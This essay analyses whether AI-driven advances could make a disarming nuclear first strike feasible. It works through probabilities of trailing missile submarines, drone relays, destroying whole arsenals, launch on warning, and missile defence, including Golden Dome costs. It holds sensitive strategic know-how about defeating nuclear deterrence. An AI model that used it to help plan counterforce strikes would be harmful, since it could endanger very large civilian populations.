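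If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of tracking each of ten submarines until the strike, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of tracking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 99 percent per submarine, it is about 90 percent.

| Chance of holding each boat | All of 2 boats | All of 5 boats | All of 10 boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
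| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

In practice, the outcomes of the trails are not independent. An attacker that reads the owner's naval codes, or has better sonar than the owner suspects, may be able to track every boat, so complete success can be more likely than the table suggests. An attacker that can choose when to strike can also wait for a day when every trail holds. If each of ten trails fails at random one day in ten, all ten hold on about a third of days. But the attacker has to know which trails are sound, which is difficult because a crew following a decoy believes it is following a submarine.

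Missing even one submarine matters a great deal because a single boat can carry many warheads. The largest missile submarine ever built, the Soviet Typhoon, carried 20 missiles with ten warheads each, according to The Space Review. American submarines today carry about 70 warheads each, if the total of 970 is spread evenly over 14 boats. A Chinese boat has 12 missiles, so even with one warhead on each it would carry the dozen that Lieber and Press think could do terrible damage, unless missile defences stopped some of them.

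### How the United States trailed Soviet boats

During the Cold War the US Navy came closer to holding the whole Soviet missile submarine force at risk than most outside experts thought possible. Long and Green (2015) describe how in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the Hotel and Yankee classes had to sail from bases in the western Soviet Union into the Atlantic to threaten American cities. On the way they passed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where the United States and its allies could wait for them.

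SOSUS, the American network of seabed hydrophones, gave the first warning of a Soviet submarine and its rough location. It could do this from far away because of how sound travels in the ocean. Sound slows as it goes down into colder water, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. It bends towards the depth where it travels most slowly, so it stays near that depth and can cross hundreds of miles with little loss. A quiet American attack submarine, a type built to hunt ships and other submarines, then intercepted the Soviet boat and followed it, sometimes for its entire patrol. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the boat again. American crews followed so closely that in 1970 alone at least three of their submarines collided with the boats they were trailing.

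Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He was confident that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. This is strong testimony about tracking, but Jeremiah was a participant looking back, and "something quite serious" is less than sinking every boat before any could fire. The plans also left little margin. *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III*, a history published by the USS Nautilus museum, says a trailing submarine would have attacked as its target released its first missile or, in some proposals, when the trailing crew heard the missile tubes opening.

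The physicist Richard Garwin had thought it "inconceivable that a fleet-wide covert trailing operation could be long maintained", because countermeasures were inevitable and would work. Long and Green show that he underestimated the US Navy, which trailed Soviet boats routinely for years. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular date, since a successful strike requires more than finding the weapons. In *ISSF Article Review 41*, the political scientist Andrew Ross (2015) admired their research but expected critics to object to how often they describe the American capability with words such as "likely" and "could have".

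### Why trailing became harder

Garwin was right that countermeasures would come. In 1972 the Soviet Union sent the first Delta-class submarine to sea. Its missiles could fly 4,210 nautical miles (about 7,800 kilometres), so Soviet boats could now threaten the United States without passing the Atlantic chokepoint. In the mid-1970s the navy tested firing the missiles from the pier. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021), the boats could then spend most of their time in port, ready to sail at short notice.

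The Soviet navy protected its missile submarines in bastions, home waters guarded with mines, ships, aircraft and sensors. Some of these waters were under Arctic ice, where the American chief of naval operations expected the boats to wait as a strategic reserve. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) called the bastion strategy a tribute to American anti-submarine warfare. In its Maritime Strategy of 1986, the US Navy announced that its attack submarines would enter the bastions to threaten the boats there. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but 50 by 2022.

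Quieter Soviet boats were also harder to follow once found. Passive sonar alone gives the direction of a sound but not the distance to its source. To work out the distance, the trailing crew has to take bearings from several positions, which means moving around the target faster than it travels, without making enough noise to alert it. American submarines could do this in the Cold War because they were faster and much quieter than the boats they followed. Stefanick judges that trailing by passive sonar is unreliable over long periods without those two advantages.

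He thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead. US naval intelligence has assessed Russia's newest missile submarines, the Borei class, as only marginally noisier than its Severodvinsk attack submarine. An American general described the Severodvinsk in 2021 as nearly as quiet as American boats. China's missile submarines are probably noisier, but China has a strong incentive to make them quieter.

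Instead of trailing submarines, an attacker could attach a beacon to each one's hull. Stefanick considers this impractical because a signal strong enough for the attacker to detect at long range would also alert the owner. A navy can also use existing robots to inspect its hulls before every patrol.

### Searching for a boat that left port unseen

If no one follows a submarine out of port, the attacker has to search for it, and Stefanick works through an example to show how long this takes. He assumes that Russia and China each have a bastion of about 3 million square kilometres, with five missile submarines at sea in it. Ten American attack submarines search one bastion. Each travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects any missile submarine within 10 kilometres, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. The five missile submarines patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each,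 and the Americans know the boundaries.

Two attack submarines can cover one such area in 1,500 hours, or about 63 days. That would be enough if the target stayed still, but a moving boat can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after t days is then about

P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

where e is about 2.718. After 63 days the chance is 63 percent, and it takes about three times as long to reach 95 percent. After some 180 days the hunters have a 77 percent chance of having found all five boats. After 60 days the chance is about 10 percent, and there is a 28 percent chance that they have found only one or two.

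These assumptions favour the attacker. Its sonar never raises a false alarm, and nobody tries to stop the attacker. The calculation also counts a boat as found if the hunters detect it once, but for a disarming strike they must track the first boat until they have found the last. Stefanick concludes that the attacker's most plausible option is to start trailing each boat in peacetime, as it leaves port. A retired American naval intelligence officer urged Congress in 2018 to do this for every patrol by a Chinese missile submarine.

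If a navy needs about three submarines to keep one on station, trailing five Russian and five Chinese submarines would take 30 of the 50 American attack submarines. The same submarines would also have to protect aircraft carriers and sink an invasion fleet in a war over Taiwan.

Searching for American missile submarines would be much harder. They patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, at least ten times the area in Stefanick's example. With the same number of hunters and the same detection range, the search that took 180 days would take about five years. It would take even longer in practice, because the real detection range would be shorter.

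### Drones that follow submarines

Underwater drones could, in principle, make up for the shortage of attack submarines. An attacker could station them outside an enemy port, and each could follow one missile submarine through its patrol. Baker (2024) writes in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that drones are already transforming the ability to detect and shadow vessels, including missile submarines. She urges American policymakers to plan for a time when sensors are so common that their own submarines are vulnerable.

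Energy is one obstacle to following submarines with drones. Stefanick cites a study from China's Dalian Naval Academy that calculated the range of Proteus, a large American drone, with a more advanced power source fed by hydrogen and oxygen. At 9.3 kilometres an hour, a missile submarine's patrol speed, it could travel about 2,780 kilometres in about twelve days. At 19 kilometres an hour, it would run out of energy after 560 kilometres, in little more than a day. Following a ten-week patrol would therefore take at least six such drones in turn, not counting their journeys to and from the submarine. The submarine could also outrun the drone by sprinting at more than 35 kilometres an hour, though this would make it noisier for a while.

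Diesel engines would give a drone more range, but they are noisy. A small nuclear reactor would give it enough endurance, but the drone would then need the same costly quieting as a submarine. Stefanick expects such a drone to cost nearly as much as an attack submarine while lacking the abilities that a crew provides.

A drone trailing a submarine must call for its replacement by sound, because radio hardly penetrates seawater. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal across 10 kilometres, which he considers generous because signalling that far takes a loud source that the submarine might detect. If the submarine could go anywhere in an area of 10 million square kilometres, the attacker would need about 100,000 drones at sea to have a replacement within 10 kilometres wherever one was needed. For comparison, the US Naval Oceanographic Office aims to deploy more than 50 underwater gliders around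 the world to measure the ocean, according to Strachan (2026), in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains*.

The number of drones needed falls quickly as the signalling distance grows. At 50 kilometres, 4,000 would be enough, though the submarine's crew would notice the louder signal even more easily. Two drones could also trail the submarine together, with one surfacing to report by satellite while the other kept listening. A replacement could then head for the right place from far away, so the attacker would need far fewer than 100,000 drones. But each surfacing drone would risk detection, especially in a bastion, and would have to catch up with the submarine afterwards.

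Navigation makes the handover harder. Satellite positioning signals don't reach a submerged drone, so it has to estimate its position from its own speed and heading, and the error grows as it travels. An error of 1 percent of the distance travelled would be 10 kilometres after 1,000 kilometres, enough for a replacement to miss the meeting point.

A small drone also carries a short hydrophone array close to its own machinery, so it hears less than an attack submarine and would have to stay nearer its target. Its software must cope with currents, reefs and fishing nets, and decide whether it is still following the right vessel. Furgolle (2026), in a study for the French institute Ifri, describes the move from automated underwater vehicles to truly autonomous ones as still in its infancy. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that long-range underwater drones are cheap and expendable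 but lack the speed, endurance and stealth of American attack submarines, and have no crew to make decisions on the spot. Better AI could supply much of the missing judgement, but it cannot increase a drone's battery capacity or make radio work through water.

That difference is also central to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), in which Bruce Jones and David Victor argue that physics, "for now", leaves the seas far from transparent. On land, drones and weapons can share targets by radio in a "kill web", a network in which any sensor can direct any weapon. The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes their case as saying that physics sharply limits such networks underwater, so stealth will decide who has the advantage there. This conclusion fits Stefanick's calculation, in which the number of drones depends mainly on how far they can communicate without giving themselves away,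 and Sanchez's finding that new sensors pose no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are safe now.

Current programmes are some way from producing a fleet of trailing drones. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that Boeing's Orca, the US Navy's very large underwater drone, is about five years late. Manta Ray, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is about a decade from being operational. Jones told O'Connor that Washington had repeatedly started and stopped its large drone projects.

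China is building more types of undersea drone. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, counts at least five extra-large models in service or development, and says that China intends to use them against American submarines and the surveillance system that supports them. Horowitz describes a Chinese effort to offset the American lead under water by combining large drones with smaller, cheaper ones.

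### The defender's advantage near home

Stefanick mainly argues that better sensors and drones will help navies protect their missile submarines sooner and more cheaply than they will help an enemy hunt them. Both sides will have similar technology, but the defender can use it in its own waters, while the attacker has to operate far from home and in secret.

Sensors and vehicles cost more to operate far from home. Near its own coast, a navy can connect seabed sensors to the shore by cable and give its drones underwater charging stations. An American drone would spend much of its energy reaching a Chinese bastion. Stefanick thinks that, for roughly equal spending, China could keep far more drones protecting its submarines than the United States and its allies could keep hunting them. The defender can also record the same stretch of sea for years and match the recordings to known ships, which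 gives its neural networks better training data.

The defender doesn't have to hide, so it can use active sonar freely. It can separate the loud transmitters from silent receivers, which is called multistatic sonar. A hunter can hear the transmitters but can't locate the receivers, so it doesn't know which way to turn. Russia has reportedly developed Harmony, a network of seabed sensors with a control centre on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, and has placed another sonar system up to 160 kilometres from its coast.

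While an attack submarine searches for a missile submarine, the defender's sensors search for the attack submarine. If the sensors are three times as likely on any given day to find the hunter as the hunter is to find its target, the chance that they find the hunter first is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. If five hunters each pursued a different boat at those odds, the chance that all five would find their targets before being found would be about one in a thousand. The defender can improve its odds by adding sensors, and the attacker by sending more submarines, which cost much more than sensors.

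A missile submarine can help its own side detect any follower by sailing past sensors whose positions its crew knows. Navies call this "delousing". In 1972 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union regarded trailing Western missile submarines as risky and unworkable, partly because it expected this precaution.

Decoys also slow the hunt. In shallow water, a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine may be enough, because at long range the water strips out many of the high frequencies that would distinguish the recording from the real boat. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and lead pursuers away from the real one over a range of about 1,400 kilometres, though outsiders cannot confirm how well it works. If a hunter meets a false contact after every ten hours of searching and needs ten hours to rule it out, the search takes twice as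 long. Stefanick's 180 days would become 360, and the hunter would be exposed to the defender's sensors throughout.

Once the defender knows where a hunter is, the defender's aircraft and ships can pursue it under cover from shore-based air defences. The defender can also lay mines that operators switch on and off from land. A mine can damage a submarine only within tens of metres, so mines work best near ports and in narrow or shallow passages.

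American missile submarines depend much less on such measures. After an escorted passage from port to deep water, they patrol alone and rely on quietness and the size of the ocean. This frees the rest of the US Navy for other work. Russia and China have to reserve ships, aircraft and attack submarines to guard their bastions, but they can defend a known area close to home. Stefanick considers American boats at sea essentially invulnerable, while he expects only that some Russian and Chinese missile submarines will still be able to retaliate.

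Attackers can use some of the same tools. Stefanick cites a 2023 Hudson Institute study that urges the US Navy to use decoys, jammers and drones to help its submarines fight their way into the bastions. Noise from an attacker's decoys could mask a real submarine, just as a defender's decoys do. But this approach suits a war that has already begun. An attacker planning a disarming strike wants to avoid warning the defender, and unexplained noise at sea would do so.

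### Noisy boats and surprise attacks

Most of Stefanick's argument concerns a long crisis or conventional war, in which each month of searching gives the defender more chances. A sudden attack would leave less time for the defender's defences to work. China would probably send more boats to sea, lay mines and deploy decoys only after a crisis had begun. In peacetime it can look for a trailing submarine and harass it, but can't sink it without starting a war.

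An attacker that strikes without warning also has fewer submarines to follow, because it can destroy those in port. If only two Chinese submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of following each, its chance of following both would be 81 percent. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol and has no nuclear weapons except those on its submarines, so its ability to retaliate depends on that boat staying hidden.

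Louder submarines are also easier to find. In Stefanick's example, boats that were 10 dB louder might be detected from 30 kilometres instead of 10, which would cut the time needed for a 95 percent chance of finding each boat from about 180 days to about two months. Geography can help the attacker too. Chinese submarines leave a port that enemies can watch, and they reach the open Pacific by passing between islands where the United States and Japan operate sensors. Russia's Arctic submarine bases are now within 200 kilometres of NATO territory because Finland has joined the alliance.

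Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* reports a more sweeping claim from a Chinese defence-industry study that AI could leave only about one submarine in twenty able to escape an attack. Even if that were right for every boat at sea, an attacker would have only a 60 percent chance of destroying all of a ten-boat force, compared with 90 percent for a two-boat force. The claim is therefore more alarming for a country that keeps few boats at sea.

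The United States might therefore be able to track all of China's missile submarines on some days in peacetime, as it once tracked many Soviet ones, but outsiders don't know how often it trails them or how many are usually on patrol. China can reduce the danger without a technical breakthrough by keeping more boats at sea. With four on patrol instead of two, an attacker's chance of tracking them all falls from 81 to 66 percent. The attacker would also have to trail all four from port without being noticed, and if China detected even one of the followers, it might disperse its mobile missiles on land.

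## Destroying a whole arsenal at once

A state that wants to disarm a rival has to defeat hardening, mobility and concealment at sea within the same hour. As with following several submarines at once, an attacker can be very likely to succeed against each weapon and still be unlikely to succeed against all of them. Suppose the rival has 300 missile launchers, slightly fewer than Russia's 324, and the attacker has a 97 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average, nine launchers survive (300 × 0.03). The chance that none survives is 0.97³⁰⁰, or about one in 9,300.

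If strikes succeed or fail independently, an attacker who wants a 90 percent chance of destroying all 300 launchers needs a probability p of destroying each one such that p³⁰⁰ = 0.9. That makes p about 99.965 percent, or one failure in roughly 2,850 attempts.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that two or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
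| 90% | 30 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 97% | 9 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 99.6% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% | over 99.9% |

If each missile carries four warheads, two survivors can deliver eight and three reach Lieber and Press's threshold of a dozen. An attacker willing to accept two survivors can tolerate ten times as many failures as one that accepts none. To be 90 percent confident of leaving no more than two, it still needs about a 99.63 percent chance of destroying each launcher, or one failure in 270.

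Real arsenals mix several kinds of weapon, so the chance of destroying a whole arsenal is the product of the chances of destroying each part. If a surprise American attack on China aimed two fuzed W76 warheads at each of the 343 silos and one missile in ten failed, about four silos would survive. If only 100 of the silos hold missiles, close to the Pentagon's count, about 1.2 loaded missiles survive on average, and there is a 30 percent chance that none does. If two Chinese submarines are also at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of following and sinking each, the chance of destroying every loaded silo and both submarines is about 25 percent. Even that figure assumes that the attack catches all 132 mobile launchers in their garrisons and that China fires nothing before the warheads land.

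### Errors that many weapons share

All of these calculations assume that failures are independent. In a real attack, hundreds of shots could fail for the same reason, such as a wrong estimate of silo hardness, a flaw in the targeting software or an unrecognized type of decoy.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the plan works as designed and destroys each launcher 99.9 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw cuts that figure to 71 percent. The average is still 97 percent, and the average number of survivors is still nine, although the actual number would almost never be close to nine. The chance that no launcher survives is now 67 percent instead of 0.01 percent, and there is a one in ten chance that about 87 survive. Shared errors therefore make both complete success and disaster more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

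An attacker also cannot easily find out which case it is in. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 2,850 attempts, a military would need about 8,500 consecutive trials without a failure. Trials on its own test ranges would also not reveal mistaken assumptions about the enemy.

### Warning time

The defender can invalidate the attacker's calculation by launching on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive. If it launched only 15 of its 300 missiles in time, it would have more to retaliate with than the nine that survive in the example.

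Pimpale, a research fellow on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists the steps in launching on warning. Sensors must detect the attack and pass the data to leaders, who must work out who is attacking, choose a response and get orders to the launch crews. The crews must then fire, and the missiles must fly clear of the area. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of an ICBM's engines at launch, about half an hour before its warheads land. Ground radars give only about 15 minutes' notice because they cannot detect missiles over the horizon.

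Lieber and Press assumed in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand a warning and respond. An attack by ICBMs alone would leave them that long. A submarine close to the coast would leave them less time, because it can fire its missiles on a low, flat path that reaches targets 3,000 kilometres inland in about ten minutes and coastal ones in under five.

But an attacker has a limited number of warheads that can arrive this quickly. The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea, carrying roughly 560 to 630 warheads. Aiming two at each Chinese silo would take 686, not counting any for garrisons, submarine bases or command posts. Warheads from American ICBMs would arrive about 20 minutes later, and by then China could have fired the missiles in any silo still intact.

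Lieber and Press proposed keeping submarines at sea past the end of their patrols while their replacements sailed on schedule, so that Russia would notice only that a few boats were late. Their whole plan used 2,890 warheads against 799 aim points in Russia. The United States now has 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. Better accuracy means each target needs fewer warheads, but an American planner would now also have to hold some back for China.

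It is unclear whether the United States, Russia or China would launch on warning. An American official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm actual detonations before retaliating. A 1981 American directive also ruled out relying on launching missiles on warning alone, but aimed to keep Soviet planners unsure how the United States would respond. The Soviet Union largely planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, but Russia's 2024 policy allows nuclear use on reliable information that a massive air or missile attack has crossed its border. A Chinese military document describes firing after China has confirmed an enemy launch but before the warheads explode. Pimpale suspects that all three would wait for at least one explosion, but an attacker who relied on this could lose its cities if he is wrong.

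False alarms are the main reason to wait. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, was told in a night-time call that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a second call that it was a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from a cloud as a missile launch.

### Surprise against an alerted enemy

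Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because most of the rival's launchers, submarines and bombers are then at their bases. The attacker would have difficulty finding the few submarines at sea and striking everything else quickly enough.

A government is much more likely to consider such an attack in a crisis, when its rival has probably dispersed its forces. Destroying China's mobile launchers on the move could then take more than a thousand warheads, whereas a few dozen might destroy them all in their garrisons.

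The attacker also has to prepare without alarming its target. Lieber and Press thought the United States could ready its bombers unnoticed, but Pimpale doubts that it could activate most of them, and the tanker aircraft they need, without Russia seeing this by satellite. Several submarines near the coast are also easier to detect than one. In the 1980s Soviet intelligence ran Operation RYAN, a search for small signs that the West was planning a first strike. A defender who noticed such signs could make the attacker's plan out of date without firing anything, by sending its launchers onto the roads and its submarines to sea.

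Weapons hidden in orbit would shorten the warning further, but the Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons there. A state that did so secretly could provoke the alert it wanted to avoid if its rival found out.

### Attacks on command and communications

An attacker might try to cut the links between a government and its nuclear forces instead of destroying every weapon. The links to submarines are the most exposed, because only very low radio frequencies penetrate seawater and the large land stations that transmit them are easy targets. The United States also has transmitter aircraft, but in 1991 it stopped keeping them constantly in the air. Mobile launchers rely heavily on satellites, and each country has fairly few for this purpose. Silos can use buried cables, and spare cables are cheap to lay. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay retaliation by submarines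 but could not count on cutting off silos if the defender had prepared.

Killing the leadership would also give the attacker more time. All three governments have some way of passing launch authority to others, and Pimpale guesses the transfer would add about ten minutes to the response. But a nuclear explosion in a capital would kill a very large number of civilians. It would also kill the people best placed to surrender, a problem for an attacker who hopes a disarmed enemy will negotiate.

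Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the American command network contains more than 150 systems, from infrared satellites to flying command posts. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Governments protect these networks better than almost any others, and an intruder who must stay inside for months may be discovered. An attacker also cannot test its tools on the real network, because the test could look like the start of a nuclear attack. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which is a reason not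 to assume that any communications are secure.

Even a complete break in communications may not prevent retaliation. A British submarine commander who concludes that Britain has been destroyed opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Cutting communications therefore mostly gives the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons, which helps little if the attacker cannot find them.

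### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence could intercept weapons that survive the strike. Defenders can try to destroy a missile in any of three phases of flight. In the boost phase, while its engines burn, the missile is bright, slow and still carrying all its warheads, but this lasts only a few minutes and usually happens over enemy territory. The midcourse phase in space lasts about 20 minutes, but the missile can release decoys there, and without air resistance a light balloon travels like a heavy warhead. In the terminal phase the atmosphere slows the balloons and exposes the warheads, but defenders have only seconds to intercept them.

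The present American system works in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and each has about a 55 percent chance of destroying a warhead. If the nine surviving missiles carry four warheads each, the interceptors face 36 warheads. They can send two interceptors at eight of these and one at each of the other 28. A warhead that faces one interceptor gets through 45 percent of the time, and one that faces two gets through about 20 percent of the time (0.45²). The expected number that get through is

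28 × 0.45 + 8 × 0.45² ≈ 14

That is more than Lieber and Press's figure of a dozen. Firing four interceptors at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it to 96 percent, but the 44 interceptors then cover only 11 warheads, and the other 25 arrive unopposed. If each warhead travelled with one convincing decoy, the interceptors would have 72 possible targets, and about 24 warheads would get through.

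If the defender fired eight interceptors at each warhead, 288 in all, it would have about a 94 percent chance of stopping all 36 warheads, provided the interceptors failed independently and could tell warheads from decoys. At $70 million each, the price an American official gave in 2011, the interceptors would cost about $20 billion, not counting their silos.

A second layer in space would help much more, because destroying one missile in its boost phase removes all its warheads. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most of them are out of range of the launch sites. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for the US Congress, designed such a system to estimate its cost. The system would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to keep 20 in range, enough for two shots at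 each of ten missiles. Each interceptor would cost about $22 million and last about five years before it fell out of orbit, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year.

The CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm this defence with a large attack. Nine missiles left over from a disarming strike would be much easier to stop. If the space interceptors also had a 55 percent chance of success and covered the launch sites, and the 44 ground interceptors engaged whatever got past them, less than half a warhead would get through on average, with about one chance in five that at least one landed. This estimate ignores decoys, and the 55 percent for the space interceptors is a guess. But it shows how a defence too weak to stop a full attack could make a first strike with 97 percent success look tolerable.

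### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is trying to build such a layered defence under the name Golden Dome. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against missile attacks by all adversaries, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports a narrower first aim. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it was giving priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on American leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, is to link existing systems for that purpose. The second, due by 2035, is to add newer technology such as lasers and better sensors.

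Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space interceptors. These tests involved moving data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion. Flight tests begin in 2027. Golden Dome's first large tests also focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that would do everything in the president's order. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design, so part of the gap may exist because the Pentagon is planning a smaller system. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute gives a range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, and the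 number of space interceptors accounts for most of the difference.

Money is a more immediate problem. Golden Dome has depended mainly on a special budget bill passed in 2025, and the Senate majority leader said in September 2026 that a second one was unlikely. Guetlein had said in August that without new money "there's no Golden Dome" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon has discussed having the military services pay for some parts.

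### How an AI lead could change the costs

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has protected nuclear arsenals. He contends that every part of a disarming strike is physically possible, but that doing everything at the necessary scale has always been too expensive.

He expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country with the best AI could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in very large numbers while its rival still paid the old prices. He illustrates the effect with the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends more than the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, the defender spends less. A rival that added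 silos or missiles to restore its deterrent would then spend more on each one than the leading country spent on countering it.

The argument is strongest where the obstacle is having too few machines. Cheaper drones would make it easier to trail submarines in relays, and cheaper interceptors would allow more shots at each warhead. The argument is weaker where sensors cannot pick up a signal, because adding satellites does not help if none of them can detect the submarine. Pimpale relies on radar satellites to detect submarine wakes and on lasers to detect boats within 200 metres of the surface, but a slow, deep submarine leaves almost no wake and clouds block lasers.

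Pimpale supports the tenfold figure with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, about 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and office work for free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall to 31 to 51 percent of their current level. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to remove 68 to 80 percent of the manufacturing and launch costs.

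Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of bought components includes other companies' research. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. AI could also reduce the large sums military suppliers spend on paperwork and security clearances. These points make large savings likely, but construction and physical testing would still cost money. In his longer essay, Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of a ground interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. But each of today's silos costs $21 million, and AI does little to make digging cheaper. The combined price would fall from $91 million to about $24 million, a little under fourfold, or further if several interceptors shared a silo.

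The gap between forecasts is widest for space interceptors. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each, split evenly between launch and hardware. At the CBO's estimate of $22 million each, the same constellation would cost $2.2 trillion. Cheaper rockets explain little of the difference, because launch makes up less than 5 percent of the CBO's total. Pimpale bases his hardware price on a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an earlier American plan for interceptors in orbit, which works out at $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. He assumes that AI and mass production reduce that price about tenfold.

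Even at Pimpale's price, stopping a missile from space still costs more than adding one. He assumes that it takes 100,000 interceptors to stop ten missiles fired from one place, because each interceptor can be used only once and most are elsewhere in orbit, so each missile costs $2 billion to stop. With the CBO's more favourable figure of 780 satellites per missile, the cost is still about $156 million. A rival could defeat the constellation by placing more missiles close together. The space layer makes sense only after a first strike has destroyed nearly all of the rival's missiles, so it is useful to an attacker but a poor way to win an arms race.

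### AI progress and the speed of factories

Pimpale's date for an AI breakthrough already looks late. In his longer essay, he writes that AI in 2026 can complete tasks of about an hour 80 percent of the time, and he expects it to manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, more than three working days, about half the time. The success rates differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But METR also found that the length of task was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, AI would be able to complete a month of skilled work half the time by autumn 2027, and a year of it by autumn 2028.

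METR measured mostly software tasks, but designing an interceptor also means testing it. Pimpale accepts that experiments eventually limit development, because people can run only so many, however fast the AI works. He also names mass production as the biggest uncertainty, because much of the knowledge needed to run a production line is not written down for an AI to learn from.

He allows three to five years to build a defence. Producing 100,000 interceptors in that time would mean making about 55 to 90 a day. Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, has roughly 10,000 satellites, and SpaceX began launching them in 2019. If each interceptor weighed one tonne, launching all 100,000 would take 1,000 flights by a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes. If they lasted five years, as the CBO expects of the interceptors in its own analysis, the attacker would have to replace 20,000 every year.

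Faster AI progress therefore brings the designs forward much more than the finished weapons, and it could also help the rival. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, roughly two doublings on METR's trend. If China kept pace, it would have the AI that produced the American designs within seven months, while the United States still had years of construction ahead. The leading country would need a much longer lead, which Pimpale thinks possible because better AI speeds up development of the next generation.

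Construction on this scale would also be impossible to hide. The most promising attack Pimpale describes comes without warning in peacetime, while launchers are in their garrisons. But he treats missile defence as what makes the plan viable, and a rival that saw tens of thousands of interceptors being deployed would have years to disperse its forces and build more missiles. He replies that an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. That may be true of software, but it is doubtful when the attacker needs satellites that take years to build and the defender may respond with more trucks and decoys.

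### Whether a leader would take the risk

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI will help with parts of the problem, but they doubt that anyone would act on the result. An attacker can test a missile or a radar but cannot rehearse finding and destroying every submarine, launcher and silo at once. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

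They also expect defenders to adapt with cheap measures such as netting and decoys, which do not require AI as good as the attacker's. History partly supports them. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want another war or thought the public would not tolerate one.

Their argument does not cover every leader. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between analysts who think only near-total success matters and others who favour damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm they do. For the second group, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the example, a 97 percent success rate cuts a possible retaliation from 1,200 warheads to 36, and present interceptors cut it to about 14. A leader at peace would have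 no reason to accept 14 nuclear explosions, but one convinced the enemy was about to fire all 1,200 might order the attack.

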